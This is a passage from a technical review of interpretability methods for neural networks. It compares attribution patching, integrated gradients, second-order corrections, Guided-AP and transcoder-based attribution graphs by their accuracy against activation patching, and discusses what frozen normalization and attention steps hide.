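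Kramár and colleagues state that they evaluated ranking, not effect size. They recommend running activation patching on the components with the highest estimates, which corrects the sizes and removes false positives. To check for missed components, they patch random subsets, each containing about 1% or 3% of all components, and compare the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't. This gives a statistical upper bound on the largest effect among the components that ranked too low to be patched individually. The bound assumes that effects within a subset are roughly additive, so it is least reliable where components back each other up.

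## Tests of estimates that use curvature or path averages

Attribution patching and its frozen-step variants use a single slope to predict a large change. If the model's response curves between the old activation and the new one, the prediction can be badly wrong. Some newer methods average the gradient over the whole change, while others add a second-order term to the estimate.

### Integrated gradients

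Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to explain a network's output $F(x)$ relative to its output at a baseline input $x'$. The method moves along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and gives input $i$ the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt.$$

The integral is the average gradient along the line. By the chain rule, the sum over $i$ of $(x_i-x'_i)$ times the gradient is the rate at which $F$ changes with $t$. Integrating that rate gives $F(x)-F(x')$, so the scores add up to the total change in $F$. In practice, approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

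Averaging the slope over the path gives the correct effect in the example where normalization made attribution patching inaccurate. A patch replaces the stream $(1,0)$ with $(0,1)$, and the readout along $(1,0)$ falls from 1 to 0. The slope is 0 at the start of the path, −1.41 halfway and −1 at the end, but its average is exactly −1, which equals the change in the readout.

The number of components that move along the path determines whether such scores predict interventions. If one head moves from its old activation to its new one while the inputs to everything else come from the original run, the head's score equals the true effect of patching it. If all components move together, the scores add up to the joint change, but a single score can differ from the effect of patching that component alone. This is why averaged gradients gave 0.5 to each input of the AND neuron, although removing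 either one lowered the neuron's output by 1.

Moving one component at a time also takes several forward and backward passes to approximate a number that activation patching computes exactly in one forward pass. The joint version saves computation because it needs the same few passes however many components the model has.

The scores also depend on the baseline. For the OR function $\min(1,x+y)$ at $(1,1)$, a baseline of $(0,0)$ gives each input 0.5, while a baseline of $(0.5,0.5)$ gives both inputs zero because the output is already 1 there. With several random baselines, the scores add up to the output minus the average baseline output, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) points out.

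Zero is a particularly bad baseline for a normalized residual stream. On the straight path from zero to $x$, only the stream's length changes, so almost all of the change in the readout happens near zero, where the constant $\epsilon$ matters. For the stream $(3,0)+(0,4)$ with readout direction $(1,0)$, dividing by $\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2+\epsilon}$ with $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ gives the two parts scores of 3.31 and −2.71, which add up to the correct 0.6. Reducing $\epsilon$ to $10^{-6}$ changes the scores to 3.75 and −3.15, although the model's output is practically the same.

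The straight line is also a choice, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths from baseline to input give scores with the correct total. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, the straight line gives all the credit to $x_1$. The Shapley value gives each input half, and Sundararajan and colleagues considered it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer. They argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proposed sets of axioms that single out the method. None of these results guarantees that a score predicts what happens when one component changes.

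### Dividing a probability among layers

Direct logit attribution stops at the logits because the softmax is nonlinear. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) instead divides a token's probability among layers. It uses a path that starts at a baseline vector, the average hidden vector over the sequence, and passes through the residual stream after each chosen layer. The method applies the final normalization, the unembedding and the softmax at every point on the path, so it doesn't freeze the normalization scale. Each layer gets credit for the segment of the path that ends at the residual stream after that layer.

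With $p(h)$ as the probability read from stream $h$, layer $j$ receives

$$\int_0^1 \nabla p\big(h_{j-1}+t(h_j-h_{j-1})\big)^\top (h_j-h_{j-1})\,dt = p(h_j)-p(h_{j-1}).$$

The intermediate values cancel in the sum, which leaves the final probability minus the baseline probability. The right-hand side is the difference between two successive logit-lens readings, which Nguyen's default calculation uses without any gradients. For whole layers, integrated gradients therefore give the same result as subtracting one logit-lens probability from the next. They would matter if a researcher wanted to divide a layer's share among its heads.

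In one example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi. For the token "anoi", the last layer receives 0.59 of the probability and the two layers before it receive about 0.19 and 0.18. For the earlier token "capital", layer 12 receives 0.96. Layer 12 was the first layer Nguyen chose, so its share includes everything layers 1 to 11 contributed, and adding layer 6 to the list would move some of that credit to layer 6. Layer 14 receives −0.08 for the same token because the readable probability fell there.

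These shares describe when an answer becomes readable. They leave out what a layer contributes through later attention and MLP layers, so a layer that gathers the necessary facts can have a share of zero. Nguyen proposes testing whether ablating the layers with high shares does the most damage, but reports no such test.

### The readout direction in READ

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) applies path averages to VideoMamba, a state-space model that classifies video. State-space models carry information along a sequence in a running state instead of using attention. Like a transformer, VideoMamba has a residual stream and a final normalization, so the same geometry applies.

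Because normalization cancels changes in the stream's length, the part of the ordinary readout direction that lies along the stream does not affect the logit's sensitivity. Trędowicz and colleagues calculated that this part was 32% to 44% of the direction's length. Removing it turns the direction by about 19 to 26 degrees, so most of the direction remains useful.

They found that the gradient at the final stream was not a good substitute, because the blocks (VideoMamba's layers) make large changes. The median block moved the stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first block by 97%. READ therefore averages the gradient separately over each block's own change:

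$$g_\ell = \int_0^1 \nabla f(x_{\ell-1}+t\,m_\ell)\,dt,$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of block $\ell$ and $f$ is the normalized readout. The product $g_\ell^\top m_\ell$ is exactly the change in the readout when the block's output joins the stream. Using final-stream gradients instead, the blocks' scores added up to only 24% to 35% of the total from the ordinary readout direction. Averaging takes no further runs of the model, since the formula needs only vectors that the original run already produced.

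The score still depends on the order of the blocks. Suppose a model writes $(3,0)$ and then $(0,4)$, with readout direction $(1,0)$. Adding $(0,4)$ lowers the readout from 1 to 0.6, so it scores −0.4, which is its exact direct effect. If the model writes $(0,4)$ first, it scores 0, even though deleting it from the final stream would still raise the readout by 0.4. So a path that follows the layer order gives the exact direct effect only for the last layer.

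Trędowicz and colleagues tested the scores by restoring parts of a video from highest-scoring to lowest, removing them in the same order, and measuring the gap between the two resulting curves. On Kinetics-400, a set of human-action videos, the gap was 0.414 with the ordinary direction, 0.439 with the final gradient and 0.452 with the path average. On Something-Something v2, which shows people handling objects, the figures were 0.373, 0.384 and 0.390. When they ranked whole frames on the second dataset, the ordinary direction did about as well as the path average. Correcting for normalization helped modestly, and READ still does not account for how later blocks respond to earlier ones.

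### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, include those responses. Let $M$ be the model's output as a function of one component's activation $a$, and let a patch change $a$ by $\delta$. The true effect is

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a) = \nabla M^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta + \Phi.$$

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, so the second term measures curvature in the direction of the patch. $\Phi$ contains all higher-order terms.

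Computing the full Hessian $H$ is impractical for a large activation, but the correction needs only the vector $H\delta$. To compute this Hessian-vector product, the program takes the dot product of the gradient with $\delta$ and differentiates the result. The dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$ then gives the curvature term.

The curvature correction is exact for a quadratic output. In the robot-control example, a prediction is off by 0.1 and a patch shifts it by −0.6. The gradient estimate of the change in squared error is −0.12, and adding the curvature term of +0.36 gives the true change of +0.24.

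Normalization is not quadratic, so the curvature correction does not make the estimate exact. When a patch replaces $(1,0)$ with $(0,1)$, the corrected estimate is −0.5, half the true effect of −1. Zhang and Wang therefore also split a patch into $K$ equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at the start of each step. With five steps, the estimate in this example is −1.02. If the curvature changes smoothly, their bound on the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/K^2$, so five steps reduce the bound by a factor of 25.

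They also propose a reliability score,

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M^\top\delta|},$$

which compares the curvature term with the original estimate. At a score near 1, the correction can double the estimate or cancel it. Across 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the cases where the estimate was off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged cases were that bad.

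Zhang and Wang recommend computing the score for every component and correcting only those above a threshold. They report that in GPT-2 Small this gave 97% of the full improvement for 28% of the computation. But the numerator of the score is twice the correction, so once the score is computed, correcting each estimate takes one addition. Skipping the unflagged components saves only those additions. The score is more useful for choosing where to run several steps or an actual patch.

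### Results on attention heads

Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects across heads. The table shows some of their results. They computed the path average for one head at a time, with ten points on each path. In the indirect object identification (IOI) prompts they swapped the names, and in the others they replaced one token with a random token. "Later year" is the task of completing a range of years.

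| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Path average | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| GPT-2 Small, later year | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 41.35 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 | 75.07 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 | 63.25 |
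| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run | 30.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run | 71.35 |

The correction worked very well for indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Llama. But in Pythia-410M, applying it in a single step more than doubled the error on that task, because the patches were so large that a quadratic curve fitted at the starting point overshot. Using five steps brought the error below its original level.

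On factual prompts, the methods hardly helped. Llama's error was still 48.69% with five steps. Insufficient correction for curvature doesn't easily explain this. With enough points, a path average for one head must converge to that head's true patching effect, so its error should approach zero. On the factual prompts where Zhang and Wang ran both, the path average and the five-step correction agreed to within about half a percentage point, but both were far from the supposed true effects. Adding points didn't help on Pythia's IOI prompts either, where the error was 17.26% with ten points and 18.47% with 35. The response may change too sharply between the sampled points, but the close agreement suggests that the estimates and the reference patches measured slightly different interventions. Until someone checks this, the factual results are weak evidence about the limits of second-order methods.

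In their text, Zhang and Wang claim a much larger reduction in the top-five error for attention heads, 72% to 90%. Those percentages match a different table, which gives the median error over all heads and prompts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one step lowered the median from 5.4% to 0.5%, a reduction of about 90%. On the factual prompts in the table above, one step lowered the error on the top five heads by only 14%. A typical head has a small effect that a quadratic approximation describes well, so the median can improve greatly while estimates for the most important heads remain poor. The top-five error matters more than the median for finding a circuit.

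The second-order correction sometimes raises the rank of an important head that attribution patching underestimates. Head L4H11 in GPT-2 Small, which detects repeated names, ranked 7th of 144 by its true effect of 0.765 on the IOI prompts. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. One second-order step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, and the reliability score of 1.32 correctly indicated that the original estimate was unreliable. With the correction, the estimated top 20 heads matched the true top 20 completely, compared with 95% before. The rank correlation over all heads barely changed, from 0.568 to 0.567, so the benefit came from a few heads near the cut-off.

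### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network's downstream response and little from the curvature of the patched component. For neurons, they compared the curvature of the full output with $\phi''(z)$, the second derivative of the activation function at the neuron's input $z$. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 across models and had a correlation of 0.04. Using $\tfrac12\phi''(z)\delta^2$ as a correction produced errors above 750%.

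This comparison omits a necessary factor. If $u=\phi(z)$ is the neuron's activation, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{dM}{du}\,\phi''(z) + \frac{d^2M}{du^2}\,\phi'(z)^2.$$

The local curve contributes the first term, in which $dM/du$ measures how strongly the neuron affects the output and in which direction. Because this factor varies greatly between neurons and is negative for many of them, $\phi''(z)$ alone would correlate poorly with the full curvature even if the later network were linear.

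The paper's own measurements on neurons suggest instead that the curvature of the neuron's own activation function causes most of the error in estimates made at its input. In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2% at the neuron's input and 4.3% at its output. The true effect is the same in both cases, because setting the input to its value on another prompt produces the same activation as setting the output directly. Only the estimate at the input has to approximate the activation function. The samples differed in size, but Pythia-2.8B showed the same pattern, with median errors of 35.4% and 6.2%.

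This also suggests that patching neurons' outputs is a better way to estimate their effects than applying the second-order correction at their inputs, and it takes less computation. The correction lowered the error at the input from 35.2% to 11.7%, but plain attribution patching at the output has an error of 4.3%. Zhang and Wang's claim is safer for attention heads, because they patched head outputs, and the only nonlinearities after that point are in the later network.

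### Why GIM scores worse on single heads

In 12 of 13 comparisons, GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching at identifying the top five heads. On Llama's factual prompts, GIM found 24.4% of the true top five heads, while attribution patching found 46.2%.

GIM is meant to credit components that matter together. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), a retitled version of the GIM paper, reports that GIM achieved the best results on a benchmark that tests whether a selected circuit reproduces a model's behaviour. Freezing the normalization scale removes a compensation that occurs when an experimenter patches one head. Spreading attention more evenly gives credit to redundant positions that matter little individually.

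GIM and relevance patching both halve the gradient at products, which underestimates the effect of small changes. In an example from Edin and colleagues, a query is $4X$ and a key is $5X$, so their product is $20X^2$, or 180 when $X=3$. Setting $X$ to zero lowers the product by 180. The gradient predicts 360, and halving it gives the right answer. But if a patch only lowers $X$ to 2.7, the product falls by 34.2, while the gradient predicts 36 and half the gradient predicts 18. The second-order correction is exact in both cases. Patching one head among hundreds usually changes a later layer's input only slightly, so it is closer to the second case.

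Zhang and Wang found that GIM did improve at least one measure in a smaller test on Pythia-410M, where it lowered the median error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. Finding a circuit also does not always require a joint estimate. On the circuit benchmark, their five-step correction, applied to each connection separately, beat both attribution patching and the joint path average on both of the benchmark's measures in five of six settings. They did not include GIM in that comparison.

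### Corrections from a few exact measurements

One can measure some of the errors directly instead of calculating curvature. Zhang, Zheng and Wang found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026) that attribution patching's errors on a given prompt often have the same sign for many components. Their method, Guided-AP, runs activation patching on a small sample of components and uses the errors measured there to correct the other estimates.

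For the neurons of one MLP layer, the method works as follows:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Patch 64 neurons, drawn evenly from the low, middle and high estimates, and find the median error.
3. Add that median error to the estimates of all neurons not yet patched.
4. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest original estimates outside the sample, and use the exact results for all 256 patched neurons.

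The median error has to come from a representative sample of neurons. When Zhang and colleagues took it from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction increased the average error in eight of nine settings. With a representative sample, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with spending the same time on patching only the neurons with the largest estimates. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma, so Guided-AP improved the estimated sizes of the effects more than it improved the identification of important neurons.

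Guided-AP can also learn each component's usual error from earlier prompts and correct for it. On factual prompts, this correction reduced the error in estimates of attention heads' average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, without patching on the new prompts. On indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. The training measurements over-represented cases with large estimated effects, so the learned errors may not have been typical. Where the correction helped, it was projected to break even after about 500 to 2,700 prompts.

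### Cost and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues also timed the main methods on the same hardware, using 30 prompts per task and three layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons. The reported error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute true effects, and times are in seconds per layer. The second-order and path methods corrected only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

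| Method | IOI error | Facts error | Verb agreement error | IOI time | Facts time | Verb agreement time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 1.40% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Patching the largest estimates | 1.29% | 1.73% | 0.91% | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Second-order, one step | 1.32% | 1.76% | 1.03% | 18.7 | 18.7 | 18.8 |
| Second-order, five steps | 1.31% | 1.76% | 0.93% | 169.2 | 169.2 | 169.7 |
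| Path average, eight points | 1.31% | 1.76% | 0.92% | 147.1 | 146.6 | 146.1 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 0.72% | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Patching every neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 125.2 | 53.4 | 69.2 |

Patching all 14,336 neurons took less time than applying the five-step correction to 256 of them. The similar errors in the middle rows come mostly from the thousands of neurons those methods left uncorrected, so they don't show how accurate the corrections were. Plain attribution patching was also within 2% of the truth in total, so many researchers would have no reason to correct it here. The much larger errors on attention heads show that this won't hold everywhere.

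Second-order methods need a lot of compute, and some of it is unavoidable. Correcting the estimate for one component takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while patching the component gives the exact answer in one forward pass. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches. The patches ran in batches and the products did not, so better code could narrow the gap, but correcting components one at a time cannot take less compute than patching them.

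A saving is possible only if one product serves many components. Zhang and Wang describe such a calculation, in which all components change together and each one's correction comes from its part of a single Hessian-vector product. Their timings for Pythia-410M, 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components against 0.8 for attribution patching, fit this version. But component $i$'s part is then

$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j,$$

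where $H_{ij}$ contains the second derivatives that involve both $i$ and $j$. Only the first term belongs in an estimate of patching $i$ alone, and the error bounds in the paper apply to that version. The other terms can be far larger. On IOI prompts in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the root sum of squares of a head's interaction terms was typically 5.8 times its own curvature with 32 heads in the calculation, and 77 times with all 1,152.

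Flipping the sign of each component's change at random and averaging over many products makes the interaction terms tend to cancel. Zhang and colleagues tried this in place of exact measurements when learning errors from earlier prompts. It lowered the error in average effects on factual prompts by 46%, compared with 75% to 79% for the exact measurements. But it improved the averages for indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B, which the exact measurements had made worse.

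## Attribution graphs and the steps they freeze

Attribution patching and its relatives give each component one score for its effect on the output. An attribution graph also shows how intermediate units feed into one another, so it has to split the input of every unit, as well as the final logit, into contributions. MLPs are the main obstacle to making this split linear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) makes it linear for one prompt at a time by replacing the MLPs and freezing the other nonlinear steps.

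### Replacing the MLPs

The replacement is a transcoder, a wide layer trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) had already traced circuits through MLPs with transcoders. Each unit of a transcoder, called a feature, reads the stream along an encoder vector and writes along a decoder vector. Training penalizes active features, so only a few are active on any token, and researchers can often describe what a feature responds to, such as the word "digital".

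Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the stream at one layer and help to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'\le\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell} a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ the feature activations and $\hat y^\ell$ the reconstructed MLP output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 30 million, 235 and 21.7%.

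Replacing every MLP with these reconstructions gives the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers kept only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy continuations did not inflate the figure.

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, a version of the replacement model corrected for one prompt. At every layer and position, this model adds a fixed vector, called an error node, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and its reconstruction. It also keeps the attention weights and normalization scales from the original run. The only remaining nonlinear steps are the features' activation functions.

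### The weight of an edge

A target feature $t$ with encoder vector $w_t$ has input $h_t = w_t^\top x_t$, where $x_t$ is the residual stream at its position and layer. With attention weights and scales frozen, any vector written earlier, at position $p$ and layer $\ell$, reaches $x_t$ through a fixed matrix $J_{p,\ell\to t}$. This matrix is a sum over paths. Each step of a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which applies its value and output matrices, the frozen scale and the frozen attention weight.

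The vectors written earlier are the embeddings $e_p$, the features' decoder vectors times their activations, and the error vectors $\varepsilon_{p,\ell}$. The target's input is therefore

$$h_t = \sum_s \underbrace{a_s\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t} w_t^\top J_{p_s,\ell\to t}\,d_s^{\,\ell}}_{A_{s\to t}} \;+\; \sum_p w_t^\top J_{p,0\to t}\,e_p \;+\; \sum_{p,\ell} w_t^\top J_{p,\ell\to t}\,\varepsilon_{p,\ell},$$

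where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that source feature $s$ writes at layer $\ell$. Each term is the weight of one edge, so the edges into a feature add up to its input. No constant is left over because the encoders have no bias, a detail that Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, state explicitly. Biases elsewhere in the model, for example in attention layers, would need a source node of their own.

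For an edge into a logit, the readout direction divided by the frozen final scale replaces $w_t$. The path that stays in the residual stream gives the feature's DLA score, and the other paths add what later attention heads carry to the logit.

Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2 and receives 1.0 from embeddings, 2.0 from feature A, 1.0 from feature B and −0.3 from error nodes. Its input is 3.7, which exceeds the threshold, so its activation is also 3.7. Removing A lowers the input to 1.7, and the feature switches off. Its activation falls by 3.7, although the edge from A has a weight of only 2.0. So even in the local replacement model, an edge's weight is its source's contribution to the input, which doesn't always match the effect of removing that source.

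### What an exact match at one input shows

On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original model. The error nodes guarantee this regardless of the transcoder's quality. Even if the transcoder's features never fired, the match would be exact, because the error nodes would supply the MLPs' entire output.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, obtained an exact match without training a replacement. Golden held constant the normalization scales, the attention weights and the activated gates of the MLPs, much as relevance patching does, and computed the matrix of derivatives that results. Multiplying each token's embedding by its own matrix and adding the products gives the model's final vector:

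$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i.$$

The relative error was about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. Golden demonstrated the method on six model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with up to 70 billion parameters.

Golden notes that the map reproduces the output only at the input used to compute it and fails even at nearby inputs. We can see why with $x^3$. If we write it as $x^2\cdot x$ and freeze $x^2$ at its value for $x=2$, we get the map $4x$, which gives exactly 8 at that point. At $x=2.1$ it gives 8.4, but the true value is 9.26. The ordinary derivative at $x=2$ is 12, which gives a closer estimate of 9.2, but multiplying it by the input gives 24 instead of 8.

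Matching one output also leaves the matrices largely undetermined. In Llama 3.2 3B, each token's matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries, while the output has only 3,072. Freezing the other branch of each gated MLP would produce different matrices with the same output. Golden found that a few directions dominate the matrices and that many of these directions correspond to words related to the prediction. This finding describes one of many maps that reproduce the output exactly, so showing that the model depends on those directions requires an intervention.

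Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. The comparison is somewhat generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches the function's slope as well as its value. Freezing attention and scales removes part of the slope, and the transcoder's slope can differ from the MLP's.

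### Completeness and replacement scores

Since the error nodes make the totals match, a better test of a transcoder is how much of the graph runs through them. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges. If $\hat A$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

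$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I-\hat A)^{-1} - I.$$

The replacement score is the share of path strength into the logit that starts at the embeddings rather than at error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from sources other than error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the logit. Replacement is the stricter measure because errors accumulate along a path. In a chain of five steps where error nodes supply 10% of every input, completeness is 0.9 but replacement is $0.9^5 = 0.59$.

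Real graphs have a similar gap between completeness and replacement scores. On 100 prompts in Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhuo and colleagues' best transcoder averaged 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement. Ameisen and colleagues' example graph for a sentence ending "available via telephone" scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement with a cross-layer transcoder, and 0.78 and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

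A higher replacement score doesn't always mean a better reconstruction. Of the four transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues compared, the one with the second-highest score left the most variance in MLP outputs unexplained, at 32%. They attribute its high score to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for their best transcoder, which left 27% unexplained. Conversely, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Circuits Research Landscape* that fine-tuning transcoders end to end brought the replacement model's output closer to the original's without improving the replacement score.

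Absolute values also hide cancellation. If a node receives +10 and −9 from two features and +1 from an error node, the error node supplies half of the net input but only 5% of the sum of absolute values.

### Comparing predictions with interventions

Neither score involves changing the original model. To test the graphs that way, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded how much the features downstream of it changed. The influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual change. Influence over all paths also predicted the effect on the output better than direct edges alone, as expected if much of a feature's effect passes through other features.

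This correlation overstates how well a graph predicts total effects, because the test compared only the sizes of effects, not their signs, and the researchers held the original model's attention weights fixed during the ablations. They also point out that direct edges are almost certain to pass, because with attention fixed the intervention acts through the same linear paths that define the edge. Testing whether effects continue as predicted through a second and third feature is more informative.

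A broader test compared the local replacement model with the original, layer by layer, after the same change was made in each, again with attention fixed in both. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. A prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has an error of at least $1-0.8^2 = 0.36$ however it is scaled, so most of the error came from the predicted direction of the change rather than its size. Over further layers, the direction gradually became less accurate, while the size could become very inaccurate, especially with larger transcoders.

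Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen scales cause the errors in size. This is plausible because adding a perpendicular vector of equal length to the residual stream raises the true scale by 41%. The original model divides by this larger scale, but the local replacement model still divides by the old one, so the next layer receives an input 1.41 times too large. Features that respond to this input then produce outputs that are too large, which increases the error at the following layer.

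The case studies rely on coarser tests. Researchers usually change a group of related features together, often to the negative of their original activations, and choose the range of layers with the largest effect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a well-known example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku must name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph contains a "Texas" feature on the path to "Austin". When the experimenters suppressed this feature and inserted a "California" feature, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, but not that the numerical weight of any edge is accurate.

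An addition problem shows that such predictions can be roughly right but wrong in detail. For 36 + 59, suppressing features for a final digit of 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added final digits of 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from final digits of 6 and 6.

*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the pairwise ablation test to FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator. For 86 target features, it compares the influence calculated from graphs with the effects of ablations in the original model, and reports agreement comparable to that in language models. The targets came from the paper's own case studies, so agreement may be lower for typical features.

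### What the frozen steps hide

When attention is frozen, a graph can show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph contains strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it omits the important step of finding the name that had followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, in a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the earlier letter "B" without showing how the model recognized the correct option.

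An attribution graph with frozen attention patterns omits the effect of a feature that acts only by redirecting attention, as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small do. Interventions that hold attention fixed also block this effect, so they cannot reveal the omission.

Freezing the normalization scales hides the effects a feature has by changing them. A feature that changed the model's confidence through the final scale, as entropy neurons do, would have near-zero edges to the logits. A feature can also weaken a later layer's other inputs by raising the scale there, and the graph has no edge for this effect.

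The graph also omits features that are inactive on the prompt, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answered, a researcher has to know about the suppressed features and add them to the graph by hand.

### Attributing attention scores

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recover part of the missing explanation. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the streams at two positions. If each stream is a sum of feature vectors $v_i$ times their activations $a_i$, plus a bias and an error, then

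$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_i\sum_j a_i a_j\, v_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j + \text{terms with biases and errors},$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. Each term belongs to one feature at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to, so the method reports interactions between pairs without dividing them.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that retrieved the name attended to features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the "Sally" position, but only from the attention-score calculations of 3% to 10% of the model's heads. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. When they froze the attention of all other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough to produce this change. They suspect this is due to the Hydra effect, in which later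 heads attend to the name when earlier ones stop.

They also wanted to know which heads carry each edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore used features of the residual stream at every layer, found with sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct their own input. An edge now crosses only one layer, and its attention part splits exactly among that layer's heads. However, the original MLPs lie between the features again, and attributions through them are gradients that may hold only near the prompt.

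The extension still linearizes the normalization before the queries and keys. It also doesn't split the attention weights, which depend on the differences between positions' scores. Adding 5 to every position's score leaves all the weights unchanged, so a pair of features can have a large attribution without affecting where the model attends. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores of the other positions, but they have to look for the important ones by hand.

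Open tools have begun to include attention as well. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, can now generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B using a method from the OpenMOSS group. The method adds separate nodes for attention and traces the feature pairs that contribute to them.

### Tests of the transcoder's mechanism

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) constructed an example in which a transcoder matches a network's outputs perfectly but does not follow its steps. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it decides whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines them. With enough pressure towards sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers without ever activating a second-layer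 feature. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Erasing the two comparisons before the second layer would destroy the original network's answer, but this could not be predicted from the transcoder's circuit.

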